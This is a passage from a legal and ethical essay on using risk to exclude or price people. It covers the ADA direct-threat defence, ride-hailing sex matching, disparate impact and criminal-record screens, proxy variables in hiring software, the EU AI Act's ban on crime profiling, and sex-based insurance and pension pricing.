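This is hard to reconcile with *Johnson Controls*, where the Court left women to weigh such risks for themselves. The Court distinguished the cases on the ground that Johnson Controls had excluded almost all women by category, whereas the regulation requires evidence about one worker's health. That explains why the employer must assess each person, but it does not fully explain why a man with hepatitis has less right to risk his own liver. The requirement did help Echazabal, since an appeals court later found enough doubt about the quality of Chevron's medical assessment to let his case continue, partly because the doctors Chevron relied on were not liver specialists.

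The Court upheld the regulation partly by deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. It abandoned that doctrine of deference in 2024 but said that doing so did not undo earlier decisions that had relied on it, so *Echazabal* still stands.

### An applicant with epilepsy

Suppose Lena applies to drive a parcel van around a city. She has epilepsy, takes medication and has not had a seizure for six years. She has an ordinary driving licence and a clean record. The firm's hiring tool infers a medical condition from a gap in her work history and an answer about medication, and marks her "high risk: reject".

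The occupational qualification exception does not cover disability, so the firm cannot use it, but its logic is still a useful check on the aid's reasoning. Safe driving goes to the essence of the business. But many people with epilepsy go years without a seizure, and a neurologist can assess Lena, so a blanket rule against people with epilepsy would fail under either alternative in *Criswell*. If the aid had rejected Lena for her sex or age, the firm would actually have to meet that test.

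Under the ADA, the aid goes wrong before it estimates Lena's risk, because an employer may not ask about disabilities before making an offer. It may ask whether an applicant can do the job. After a conditional offer, it can require a medical examination if it requires one of everyone entering the same kind of job. The firm should therefore remove the medication question, stop the aid from guessing at diagnoses, and consider Lena's health only after making her an offer.

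It can then work through the direct-threat factors. Lena's epilepsy may last for life, but the relevant danger is her present risk of a seizure. The possible harm is severe, since a driver who loses consciousness can kill someone, and it could happen on any shift. Its likelihood depends on her history. Suppose her doctor puts her chance of a seizure in the next year at 2%, and she would drive for 1,000 hours, about 11% of the year. If a seizure is equally likely at any hour, her chance of having one at the wheel is about 0.23%. For an applicant who had a seizure last month and has an estimated 50% chance of another within the year, it would be about 5.7%.

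The second applicant is probably a direct threat in this job, at least for now, unless an accommodation helps. If lack of sleep triggers the seizures, regular daytime shifts might help. The firm doesn't have to remove driving from a driver's job, but it could consider the applicant for a vacancy in the warehouse.

Lena's case is much stronger, but she could still lose, because some courts have found even a small risk significant where the harm would be grave. The firm should compare her with the other people it hires. If it hires drivers with recent speeding convictions, it would struggle to explain why Lena's much smaller crash risk is intolerable. Western Air Lines had a similar problem with its recovering pilots.

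| What the aid uses or produces | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and driving record, requested from every applicant | Passes | Evidence about the person's driving |
| Epilepsy inferred from a gap in employment | Fails | A guess about disability before an offer |
| Average crash rate for people with epilepsy, used alone | Fails | Says little about this applicant's present ability |
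| Date of last seizure and a neurologist's report, after an offer | Passes | Current medical evidence, if the firm examines all new drivers |
| "High risk: reject" with no medical review | Fails | No individual assessment |
| "Ask a doctor whether the applicant can drive safely", after an offer | Passes | Leads to an individual assessment |
| Rejection after a doctor finds frequent seizures that no accommodation would address | Probably passes | Meets the direct-threat test |

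The answer changes if the job involves driving a heavy truck across state lines. Federal safety rules have long disqualified people with epilepsy from driving such trucks, although the government grants individual exemptions, usually after eight years without a seizure. In *Albertson's v. Kirkingburg* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed a company to insist on the federal vision standard for truck drivers, even though the driver in the case had a waiver from an experimental programme. The aid can therefore apply a binding federal rule, but it needs the current version and information on which vehicles the rule covers.

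UPS required drivers of its lighter vehicles to pass the federal hearing test for drivers of heavy trucks, which excluded deaf applicants. In *Bates v. UPS* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the BFOQ test does not govern disability cases, but that UPS still had to justify using the federal standard for lighter vehicles as a business necessity. Employers can use this defense when they apply a safety standard to everyone in a job, rather than judging one worker dangerous. They must show that the standard is related to the job and that no reasonable accommodation would enable the excluded person to work safely.

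### Matching women with women drivers

Ride-hailing companies now use sex as a safety criterion on a large scale when matching riders with drivers. Lyft launched Women+ Connect in 2023, and AP's *Uber's women-only option goes nationwide in the US* reports that Uber extended a similar feature across the country in March 2026. A woman can request a woman driver for a trip, reserve one in advance, or set a general preference that makes a match more likely. Women drivers can also request women passengers. About a fifth of Uber's American drivers are women.

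Evidence supports the safety rationale for the feature. The New York Times' *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (2025) describes internal studies in which Uber found that pairing female passengers with female drivers made trips safer. The investigation also found that the company delayed some of its most promising safety measures.

Male drivers sued Uber and Lyft in California in November 2025. Almond and Ruud (2025) argue in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act* that Uber's feature letting women ask for a woman driver means fewer rides for the two of them and reinforces a stereotype that men are more dangerous than women. Almond has a rating of 4.98 stars after more than 3,300 rides, and Ruud has 5 stars after more than 13,700. They overstate the loss when they say that men can serve only the male half of Uber's passengers while women can serve all of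 them, because men still drive women who have not asked for a woman driver. Courthouse News reports that the Lyft drivers make the same complaint about stereotypes.

Bloomberg Government's *Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women’s Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim* (2026) explains that the drivers sued under the Unruh Act, a California law that bans sex discrimination by businesses and has few exceptions. They did not sue under Title VII because it protects employees, and California treats them as independent contractors. A court would probably have asked whether the companies had a compelling reason to match by sex and whether a less restrictive measure, such as better background checks, would protect women equally well. Lawyers also pointed out that Uber faces the opposite complaint from women who say that drivers assaulted them and who have accused it of negligence for not matching by sex.

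No court has decided who is right. The judge sent the drivers' disputes to arbitration in May 2026. The Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026) reported in September that he later dismissed both proposed class actions at the drivers' request, without prejudice, so they can bring the claims again. *Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say* (Kim, 2026) reported a separate proposed class action that male passengers filed in April.

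If the drivers were employees, the companies would need a BFOQ. They could not argue that substantially all men are unsafe drivers for women. Uber recorded 2,717 reports of sexual assault in 2021 and 2022, which it says is about one in a million trips. Even if the true number is many times higher, nearly all male drivers are harmless. Passengers' preference for women would not be enough either, since a court rejected that argument when Pan American made it. The companies' best argument would be that some men will assault passengers and that nobody can identify them in advance. Male drivers would reply that the companies can look at individual records and at the trip itself.

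Uber says its matching software may respond to a late-night request in a nightlife area by favouring drivers with experience of such trips and good feedback. The company credits the software with a 10% fall in the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct, though it says nobody can reliably predict crimes. The software also scores the risk of a trip. Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent* reports that a 2023 trip that led to an assault lawsuit scored 0.81 out of 1, above the average for late-night rides in Phoenix. One score cannot show how well the software works, but using the circumstances of the trip and the driver's record at least avoids treating every man as a suspect.

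Even so, I find the matching feature easier to defend than a refusal to hire men. A passenger is choosing whom to be alone with in a car, and a male driver she passes over will usually get another request. The threshold rule from earlier also depends on the size of his loss. In February 2026, a jury ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to a woman who said that a driver had raped her. If every reported assault did that much harm, a one-in-a-million risk would amount to an average of $8.50 in harm per trip. This is a rough estimate, because the reports include assaults by passengers and vary in severity, and matching would not prevent them all. But it suggests that such a small risk could justify making a man wait a few minutes for his next fare, though not barring him from driving. The argument becomes much weaker if many women use the feature and men lose a large share of their income.

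American discrimination law protects men as fully as women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said her employer had favoured gay colleagues. The Supreme Court unanimously held that people from a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII. The ruling does not apply directly to contractors suing under California law, but it would make it harder for an employer to treat discrimination against men as less serious.

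### Proportionality in Europe and Britain

European and British law put more weight on whether an exclusion is *proportionate*, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. Under the European Union's employment directives, an employer can require a trait if the requirement is genuine, decisive for the work and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar exception. Unlike the American exception, these rules can cover race, for example when a director casts an actor, but an employer would find it very hard to justify a racial exclusion on grounds of danger.

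The EU's Court of Justice considered a case much like Western's in *Prigge v. Deutsche Lufthansa* (2011). A collective agreement ended Lufthansa pilots' employment at 60, although German and international rules allowed pilots to fly until 65 with some restrictions. The court accepted air safety as a legitimate aim but found a complete ban at 60 disproportionate because the authorities had judged that restrictions were enough. A year earlier, in *Wolf v. Stadt Frankfurt am Main*, the court had let a German fire service refuse recruits over 30. The service had evidence that few people over 45 were fit enough for firefighting and rescue, and it needed recruits who could do that work for a reasonable number of years.

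British employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and usually may not ask about an applicant's health before offering a job. If an employer rejects someone because of something connected with a disability, such as the risk of a seizure, it must show that the rejection is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Lena could argue that a firm concerned about safety should have consulted her neurologist before rejecting her.

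## Using neutral risk criteria that fall harder on one group

Many safety rules mention no protected characteristic. A common one excludes tenants and workers who have a criminal record. Such a rule can predict some danger and still exclude one group far more often than another. The sociologist Sarah Shannon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 8% of American adults, but 33% of Black men, had a felony conviction.

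Suppose a landlord gets 1,000 applications from southerners and 1,000 from northerners, and 200 of the southerners and 80 of the northerners have a criminal record. In both groups, 4% of people with a record will seriously harm a neighbour, compared with 2% of people without one. The landlord refuses everyone with a record. The rule reflects a real difference in risk, and it treats a southerner and a northerner with the same record alike. It also turns away 200 southerners and 80 northerners, and about 96% of the people it turns away would not have seriously harmed a neighbour.

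### How a model rebuilds a characteristic it cannot see

Deleting race or sex from a tool's data does not make the remaining data neutral. Suppose a haulage firm trains a hiring aid on the old risk ratings of a recruiter who disliked southerners and gave each of them 10 extra points. The firm deletes the column for region of origin but keeps each applicant's home district. Southerners make up 80% of the applicants from Eastside and 20% of those from Westside, so the recruiter added an average of 8 points per applicant in Eastside and 2 in Westside. A model that fits these ratings will add 6 points for living in Eastside, even for northerners.

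With more variables, the model can reproduce the penalty more exactly. Say half of all applicants are southerners, and four facts, such as a particular school or a former employer, are each three times as common among southerners. If the facts are independent within each group, the odds that someone with all four is a southerner are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. The model can then give that person nearly the full 10 points even though region of origin isn't an input.

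A variable can also predict danger itself, which the firm can check by comparing people within one group. In the example, the recruiter rated southerners from Eastside and Westside alike, so the district matters only as a proxy for group. A recent crash, by contrast, would probably predict further crashes both among southerners and among northerners. Criminal records often predict some harm within each group, but they also reflect where police patrol and whom they arrest.

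American law treats a proxy differently depending on why the firm uses it. If the firm chooses a district because southerners live there, that is disparate treatment, just as openly using region of origin would be (supposing the law protected it). If nobody meant to single out southerners, an applicant has to rely on a disparate impact claim.

### The three-step test

Disparate-impact law began with a power company in North Carolina. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers more often, and the company could not show that they had much to do with doing the work well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's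 *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the government on law, lists the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" for the position and "consistent with business necessity".
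3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less unequal effect.

In 2015 the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so courts can apply a similar test to a landlord's screening rule.

The first step depends partly on how one measures the effect. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, set a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The landlord accepts 80% of southerners and 92% of northerners. The southerners' rate is 87% of the northerners', so the screen satisfies the rule, although southerners are two and a half times as likely to be refused. When most people pass a screen, a decision-maker should compare the refusal rates too.

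To illustrate the third step, suppose that a quarter of the people with records in each group were convicted of violence in the past seven years, and that 10% of this quarter will seriously harm a neighbour. The other three-quarters then have a risk of 2%, the same as people with no record. If the landlord refused only people with recent violent convictions, 50 southerners and 20 northerners would lose the flat instead of 200 and 80.

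The blanket rule prevents about 11 harms and the narrower rule only seven, but the difference comes from refusing 210 more people who are no riskier than the applicants the landlord accepts. Refusing 210 people with clean records instead would also prevent four more harms.

### Blanket bans on people with records

In 1970 Buck Green, a Black man, applied for a clerk's job at the St. Louis headquarters of the Missouri Pacific Railroad. He had served 21 months in prison for refusing military service. The railroad had a policy, dating from 1948, of rejecting anyone convicted of anything more serious than a minor traffic offence. It excluded 53 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 22 of every 1,000 white ones. (By the four-fifths rule, which came later, these figures would have looked harmless.)

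The railroad gave several reasons, including cargo theft, its liability if it hired violent people, and applicants' moral character. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1975), the Eighth Circuit accepted that a record could matter but could not see how any business needed to shut out every person with a conviction permanently. In 1977 it approved an order that let the railroad consider a conviction if it took account of three things, now called the *Green factors*:

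- the nature and gravity of the offence;
- the time since the conviction or the end of the sentence;
- the nature of the job.

A fraud conviction from last year bears on a job handling cash, for example, but says much less about someone who will load trucks.

Douglas El had a much more serious record. In 2000 a contractor for SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, hired him to drive disabled passengers and dismissed him within weeks, after learning of his murder conviction. The killing happened during a gang fight when he was 15, and the conviction was 40 years old. SEPTA's contract barred anyone ever convicted of a violent crime.

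In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), the Third Circuit held that a policy of rejecting job applicants with criminal convictions must accurately separate those who pose an unacceptable risk from those who do not. The court had doubts about a lifetime ban, but SEPTA supported its policy with two experts. One specialized in violence against disabled people, who are unusually vulnerable to attack. The other, the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, said that people with old violent convictions remained somewhat more likely to be violent than people with none. El offered no expert of his own and lost. The court remarked that if he had produced evidence that former offenders eventually become no riskier than average, a jury would have had to consider it.

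Two years later Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura published such evidence. They followed people whose first arrest in New York State was in 1980. Among those arrested at 18, the risk of another arrest fell to that of other people their age after 7.7 years if the first arrest was for robbery, and after 3.8 years if it was for burglary. The study measured arrests, not violence against passengers, so it would not have settled El's case, but it shows what kind of evidence a look-back period needs. It does not support letting landlords search back 99 years, as one screening product does.

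### The federal government's change of position

In 2012 the EEOC issued guidance for employers based on the Green factors, which also recommended giving people a chance to explain their records. Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning both this guidance and the wider doctrine behind it.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact enforcement and to eliminate such liability as far as they could. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, which left the workers to sue on their own. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) notes that the Justice Department linked the opinion to the president's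 order.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes.
2. Nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group.
3. An employer who can be liable for the effect alone will be tempted to make decisions by race to even out the numbers.
4. The government may not pressure employers to do what it could not lawfully do itself.
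5. So disparate-impact law is constitutional only as a way of detecting practices that probably hide an intent to discriminate.

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

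The Office therefore reads the three steps in employers' favour. A practice meets the second step if it is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that background checks are job-related. At the third step, an alternative counts only if the applicant proves that it would work equally well, taking cost into account. On this reading, Missouri Pacific's ban might have been lawful, since a fear of cargo theft has some connection to running a railroad.

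The best replies come from the statute's history. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court found a violation where the lower courts had found no bad intent, which is hard to square with a doctrine that exists only to detect intent. The Office answers that Duke Power's record of segregation still created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. In 1989 the Court weakened the doctrine in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, and Congress responded with the 1991 Act. The opinion looks weakest in its reading of that Act. The Office holds that Congress overrode only the part of *Wards Cove* about who bears the burden of proof, but one stated purpose of the Act was to restore the earlier meaning of "business necessity", and for the third step the Act adopts the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the decision.

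The worry about quotas is more reasonable, since an employer who fears a lawsuit may find it easier to adjust its hiring numbers than to improve the rule. But an employer can replace a blanket ban with a rule about recent violence without looking at any applicant's race. In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair chance.

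The EEOC has acted on the opinion in stages. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, reports that the agency listed ten planned actions and carried out the first on July 6, 2026, when it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Another is to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent that proposal to the White House for review by October. Seyfarth, another law firm, says existing requirements stay in effect until the agency takes further action. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related.

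On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its guidance on criminal records, effective immediately, over Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal's dissent (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). JustLeadershipUSA (2026), a group led by people who have been in prison, also opposed the decision.

### What employers still have to do

Title VII remains in force, and workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits under it. Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel guide federal agencies but do not bind judges. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, that the opinion was a significant shift in the government's position but did not change the statute. A court might still adopt the Justice Department's reading, and an employer can now cite the opinion in its defence.

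The dispute bears less directly on other federal claims. The Office expressly does not address disparate-impact claims about age, because age does not get the same constitutional protection as race. The Americans with Disabilities Act has its own rule against selection criteria that screen out disabled people, unless business necessity justifies the criteria.

State law can be stricter. California's Fair Chance Act requires most employers to weigh the three Green factors before rejecting someone over a conviction. New York has a longer list, which includes the person's age at the time of the offence. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 covers AI in hiring that has a discriminatory effect, and it bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The EEOC says employers need not give up lawful practices they adopted because of the 2012 guidance. A haulage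 firm that already asks what the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it matters for the job has good reason to continue.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday is the most closely watched test of these rules for hiring software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let it go ahead on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software. The Second Circuit was less willing to hold a vendor responsible in the CoreLogic case, where the landlord had chosen the criteria.

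In June 2026 Lin allowed more claims to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One is that the software screens out disabled applicants through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which illness can cause. She also ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools assess only qualifications.

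The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, after Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000. The features came from two companies, and each customer decides whether to turn them on.

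Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If true, this weakens the claim that the software caused the harm. But applicants cannot tell what caused a rejection, so a better test would compare how often applicants in each age group advance with the feature on and off. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, and Workday says the data it handed over does not include applicants' ages. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

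### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law calls disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. It occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The landlord or employer using the criterion must then show that it is proportionate, which includes showing that no milder one would do. In the United States, the applicant has to prove that a better alternative exists. The EU's rules on race cover housing and services as well as jobs.

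The EU's Court of Justice considered a neighbourhood-based judgement of risk in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). Because of tampering and illegal connections in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, an electricity company put its meters there six or seven metres up on poles, while meters in other districts were at about eye level. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

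The court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, since the practice disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. It accepted that preventing fraud and protecting people from dangerous wiring were legitimate aims. But the company had treated every household as a suspect, including those that had never tampered with a meter, and the practice was offensive and stigmatising. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges, who had to check whether the company could have protected its network in a less harmful way. A decision aid that adds risk points for a postcode raises the same problem, although its penalty is less visible than a meter on a pole.

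### The ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The preamble's examples of such traits include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

The main exception is for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban would cover a score that rates a man as a likely burglar from his age, address and debts, even if an officer approved it. If a witness saw him leave a burgled house, the police could use software to help them examine the evidence against him. The preamble also excludes from the ban tools that do not profile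 individuals, such as software that looks for suspicious transactions by companies or uses known trafficking routes to predict where smugglers hide drugs.

Because of the word "solely", the ban may not cover a tool that combines a person's traits with their past convictions. The Act classes such police tools as high-risk and sets duties for them, such as human oversight, but these duties take effect later than the ban. The ban also covers only predictions of crime, so it doesn't apply to a tool that predicts truck crashes or unpaid rent.

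### Whether risk profiling is always discriminatory

Amnesty International thinks a ban should go much further, covering all risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. By risk profiling it means estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule, mainly from group statistics and not from conduct that concretely points to an offence. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Data about people reflects how institutions and society have treated them, and no technical correction can remove this completely.
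2. The people who build a profile also choose what to predict, so even perfect data would carry their priorities into the result.
3. Profiling therefore directs extra scrutiny at groups that already suffer discrimination.
4. The harm to them is serious, and there is very little published evidence that profiling works.
5. So states cannot justify it where the stakes are high.

Advocates of profiling reply that it makes decisions more consistent and puts scarce staff where they are most useful. Suppose 2% of all benefit claims are fraudulent, but 6% of the claims a tool flags are. Investigators who checked 1,000 flagged claims would find 60 frauds and trouble 940 honest people. If they chose claims at random, they would have to check 3,000 to find 60 frauds, and would trouble 2,940 honest people. Regulation could require the agency to test the tool, limit what happens after a claim is flagged,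 and let people contest the flag.

That is an advantage if the figures are right, but Amnesty doubts that they usually are, and the 940 people may come mostly from the same few neighbourhoods. The fourth step of Amnesty's argument is the strongest. Before an agency investigates people because of a profile, it should have to show that the profile finds more fraud than random checks do, and few agencies have published such evidence. Amnesty's claim that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory is harder to defend, because an unequal effect is not always unjustified, and the first two steps apply just as well to the caseworker who would otherwise choose whom to investigate.

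For landlords, employers and others outside those three areas, Amnesty recommends safeguards instead of a ban. These safeguards include checking for harm in advance, being open about how the profile works, consulting the people it affects, and giving them a way to have wrong decisions corrected.

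## Charging people different prices for different risks

An insurer that thinks a driver is likely to crash can charge more instead of turning the driver away. Insurers also have better figures than most landlords and employers, since they know what their past customers' claims cost. But courts in the United States and Europe have rejected some price differences even when nobody disputed the statistics behind them.

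### Actuarial fairness

The traditional standard for insurance prices is *actuarial fairness*, the principle that each insured person should pay in proportion to expected losses. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) gives its simplest form:

premium = expected loss, given what the insurer knows about the person

If premiums covered only expected claims, a driver with a 5% chance of making a $10,000 claim in the coming year would pay $500, and a driver with a 2% chance would pay $200. Real premiums also cover the insurer's costs and profit.

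The main argument for charging by risk is that uniform prices lead to *adverse selection*, the tendency of high-risk people to buy more insurance when everyone pays the same. Suppose three equal groups of people have expected losses of $200, $400 and $600, and nobody will pay more than 20% above their own expected loss. At a uniform price of $400, the safest group leaves, because its members will pay at most $240. The average expected loss among those who remain is $500, so the insurer raises the price to $500. The middle group will pay at most $480, so it leaves too, and the price rises to $600. Two-thirds of the people end up without insurance, although all of them would have bought it at a price that matched their risk.

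Adverse selection is worse when low-risk customers can leave. The law requires most drivers to buy liability insurance, so a safe driver who dislikes the price can't easily go without it. If the law also forbids every insurer to price by sex, a rival can't openly offer the safer sex a lower price. Adverse selection is a bigger worry for voluntary products, such as life insurance, when buyers know things about their health that the insurer isn't allowed to ask about.

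Prices may also affect how people behave. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) mentions that charging both sexes the same makes car insurance cheaper for men, the more dangerous drivers in its example, and that this could make driving worse overall. But when the price depends on sex, a man can't lower his premium by driving more slowly. A price based on speed would give him a reason to slow down.

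### Solidarity

Under the rival principle of *solidarity*, people share the cost of misfortune, and those at higher risk do not pay more. Public health systems mostly work this way. Someone born with a heart defect did nothing to cause it, and charging them more for it adds to their misfortune. Solidarity is less appealing when people choose their risks, since a careful driver may reasonably object to paying for someone else's speeding. It also usually needs compulsory membership or a subsidy to keep low-risk people from leaving.

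*Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Hardy, 2023) gives an example in which actuarial fairness and solidarity conflict. Tom and Jane have identical careers and retire at 65 with $1 million each, which they use to buy pensions. Tom gets $6,500 a month for life and Jane gets $5,000. Ignoring interest, the two pensions are worth the same if Jane can expect to collect hers for 30% longer, so they could be actuarially fair. Someone who believes in solidarity will object that Jane did the same work for the same pay and has less to live on each month.

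The principles can be mixed, and *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) treats them as the two ends of a continuum. The simplest compromise is to charge each person an amount halfway between their own expected loss and the average for all customers. If half of the customers have expected losses of $200 and half have expected losses of $600, the two groups would pay $300 and $500. American law sets a different compromise for individual health insurance. Insurers can't charge people more for being ill or female, but they can charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as young ones, and smokers up to 50% more.

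### What the insurer chooses to know

The price the actuarial formula gives depends on what the insurer knows about a customer, and the insurer largely decides what to find out. Suppose 20-year-olds have average losses of $1,000. One insurer asks only for age and charges them all $1,000. Another also asks about mileage and finds that the half who drive little have average losses of $600, while the rest average $1,400. A 20-year-old who drives little would pay $1,000 to the first insurer and $600 to the second, and both prices are actuarially fair.

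The formula doesn't determine which price is right or which questions the insurer should have asked. An insurer can easily ask a driver's sex, while tracking how someone brakes costs money and intrudes on their privacy. So it may charge a careful young man for being male mainly because it has never looked at his driving. Collecting all possible data would not solve the problem either, because an insurer that could foresee every crash would charge each driver the full cost of their own crashes and would no longer be insuring anyone.

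### Pensions and women's longer lives

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid equal monthly pensions to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Women's pensions cost more because women live longer on average, so the Department deducted 14.84% more from their pay than from men's as pension contributions. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the higher contributions were sex discrimination under Title VII.

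Both sides accepted that women as a class live longer than men. But many women die younger than the average man, and those women had taken home less pay throughout their careers and got nothing back for it in retirement. Title VII protects individuals, so the Court held that even a true generalisation about women could not justify charging an individual woman more.

The Department replied that nobody can know in advance which women will die early, so without the surcharge men would be subsidising women. The Court answered that people with lower risks always subsidise people with higher risks in any insurance group. Unmarried workers, for example, help pay for married workers' pensions, and "nothing more than habit" made a subsidy between the sexes seem less fair. The Court also noted that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy by race, and that Title VII plainly would not allow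 an employer to cut take-home pay on that basis. Part of the difference in life expectancy between the sexes might come from men's heavier smoking, which has more to do with habits than with sex.

Five years later, the Court considered a plan in which men and women paid in the same amount but got different pensions. Arizona let its employees put part of their wages into plans run by insurers the state had chosen, all of which used sex-based life tables to calculate pensions. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris would receive $320 a month, while a man who had saved the same amount would get $354. Arizona argued that the two pensions were worth about the same because a woman would probably collect hers for longer.

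In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court rejected this argument, which assumed that the state could use sex to predict how long Norris would live, because that was the point in dispute. The tables ignored smoking, drinking, weight and medical history. The state also could not blame the insurers for the terms, since it had chosen the insurers and signed the contracts. Justice Lewis Powell thought a sound annuity plan had to distinguish by sex, but Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that two insurers already offered plans that did not.

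Both rulings cover employers, not insurers. The Court said that insurers could keep selling annuities priced by sex, and that an employer could give its workers equal sums and let them buy whatever the market offered. It also limited the cost of changing the rules by denying refunds to the women in Los Angeles and applying the Norris ruling only to benefits from later contributions.

American courts do not always follow this principle themselves. *Statistical Discrimination* (Starr, 2023) describes how they calculate damages from tables of average earnings by race and sex. Because Black women have earned less than white men on average, a Black girl's family will typically receive much less for her wrongful death than that of an otherwise identical white boy. Starr argues that this is almost certainly illegal, but courts have rarely considered the question.

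### The European ruling and what happened to prices

A 2004 European Union directive barred insurers from setting prices by sex, with an exception. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights explains in its summary of the Test-Achats case that countries could permit different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it.

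The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) struck down the exception in *Test-Achats*. Its reasoning was narrower than the American court's. The directive was meant to bring about equal prices, and it treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes. An exception with no end date would let countries put off equal prices forever, which the court found incompatible with the equality guarantees in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court did not find fault with the statistics. Insurers had until 21 December 2012 to change their prices for new contracts.

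British insurers expected the ban on pricing by sex to raise premiums for young women drivers by about a quarter and lower those for young men by about a tenth. Once it began, a man and a woman with otherwise identical details got the same quote. But men still paid more on average, and the gap grew from about £30 when the ban began to about £100 four years later, according to car insurance figures from Confused.com, a price-comparison site.

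Part of the explanation is that prices rose generally and that men, on average, drive further, own more expensive cars and have more convictions, which insurers are still allowed to consider. Insurers may also have given more weight to factors that correlate with being male. The economist Stephen McDonald found signs of this in British quotes for young drivers, where prices rose for those in mostly male jobs relative to those in mostly female jobs.

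The European Commission's guidelines allow some pricing factors that affect one sex more than the other. For example, an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though more men have one, because the engine itself affects the risk. But it is hard to set a price for the engine that doesn't also reflect the sex of the people who tend to buy it.

### Prices that neither use nor infer a group

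Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed a way to do this, called *discrimination-free pricing*. Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers in each of two groups, and each driver has one of two types of car. A driver with car A costs the insurer an average of $500 a year in group 1 and $300 in group 2. A driver with car B costs $700 in group 1 and $500 in group 2. So car B adds $200 to the expected loss in either group, and being in group 1 adds $200 with either car. Group 1 makes up 80% of car A's drivers and 20% of car B's.

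If the insurer deletes the group from its data, it will charge the average loss for each car:

Car A: 80% × $500 + 20% × $300 = $460

Car B: 20% × $700 + 80% × $500 = $540

Car B now seems to add only $80. The price of car A includes most of group 1's extra cost, so the car is a proxy for the group, as the home district was in the haulage firm's hiring aid.

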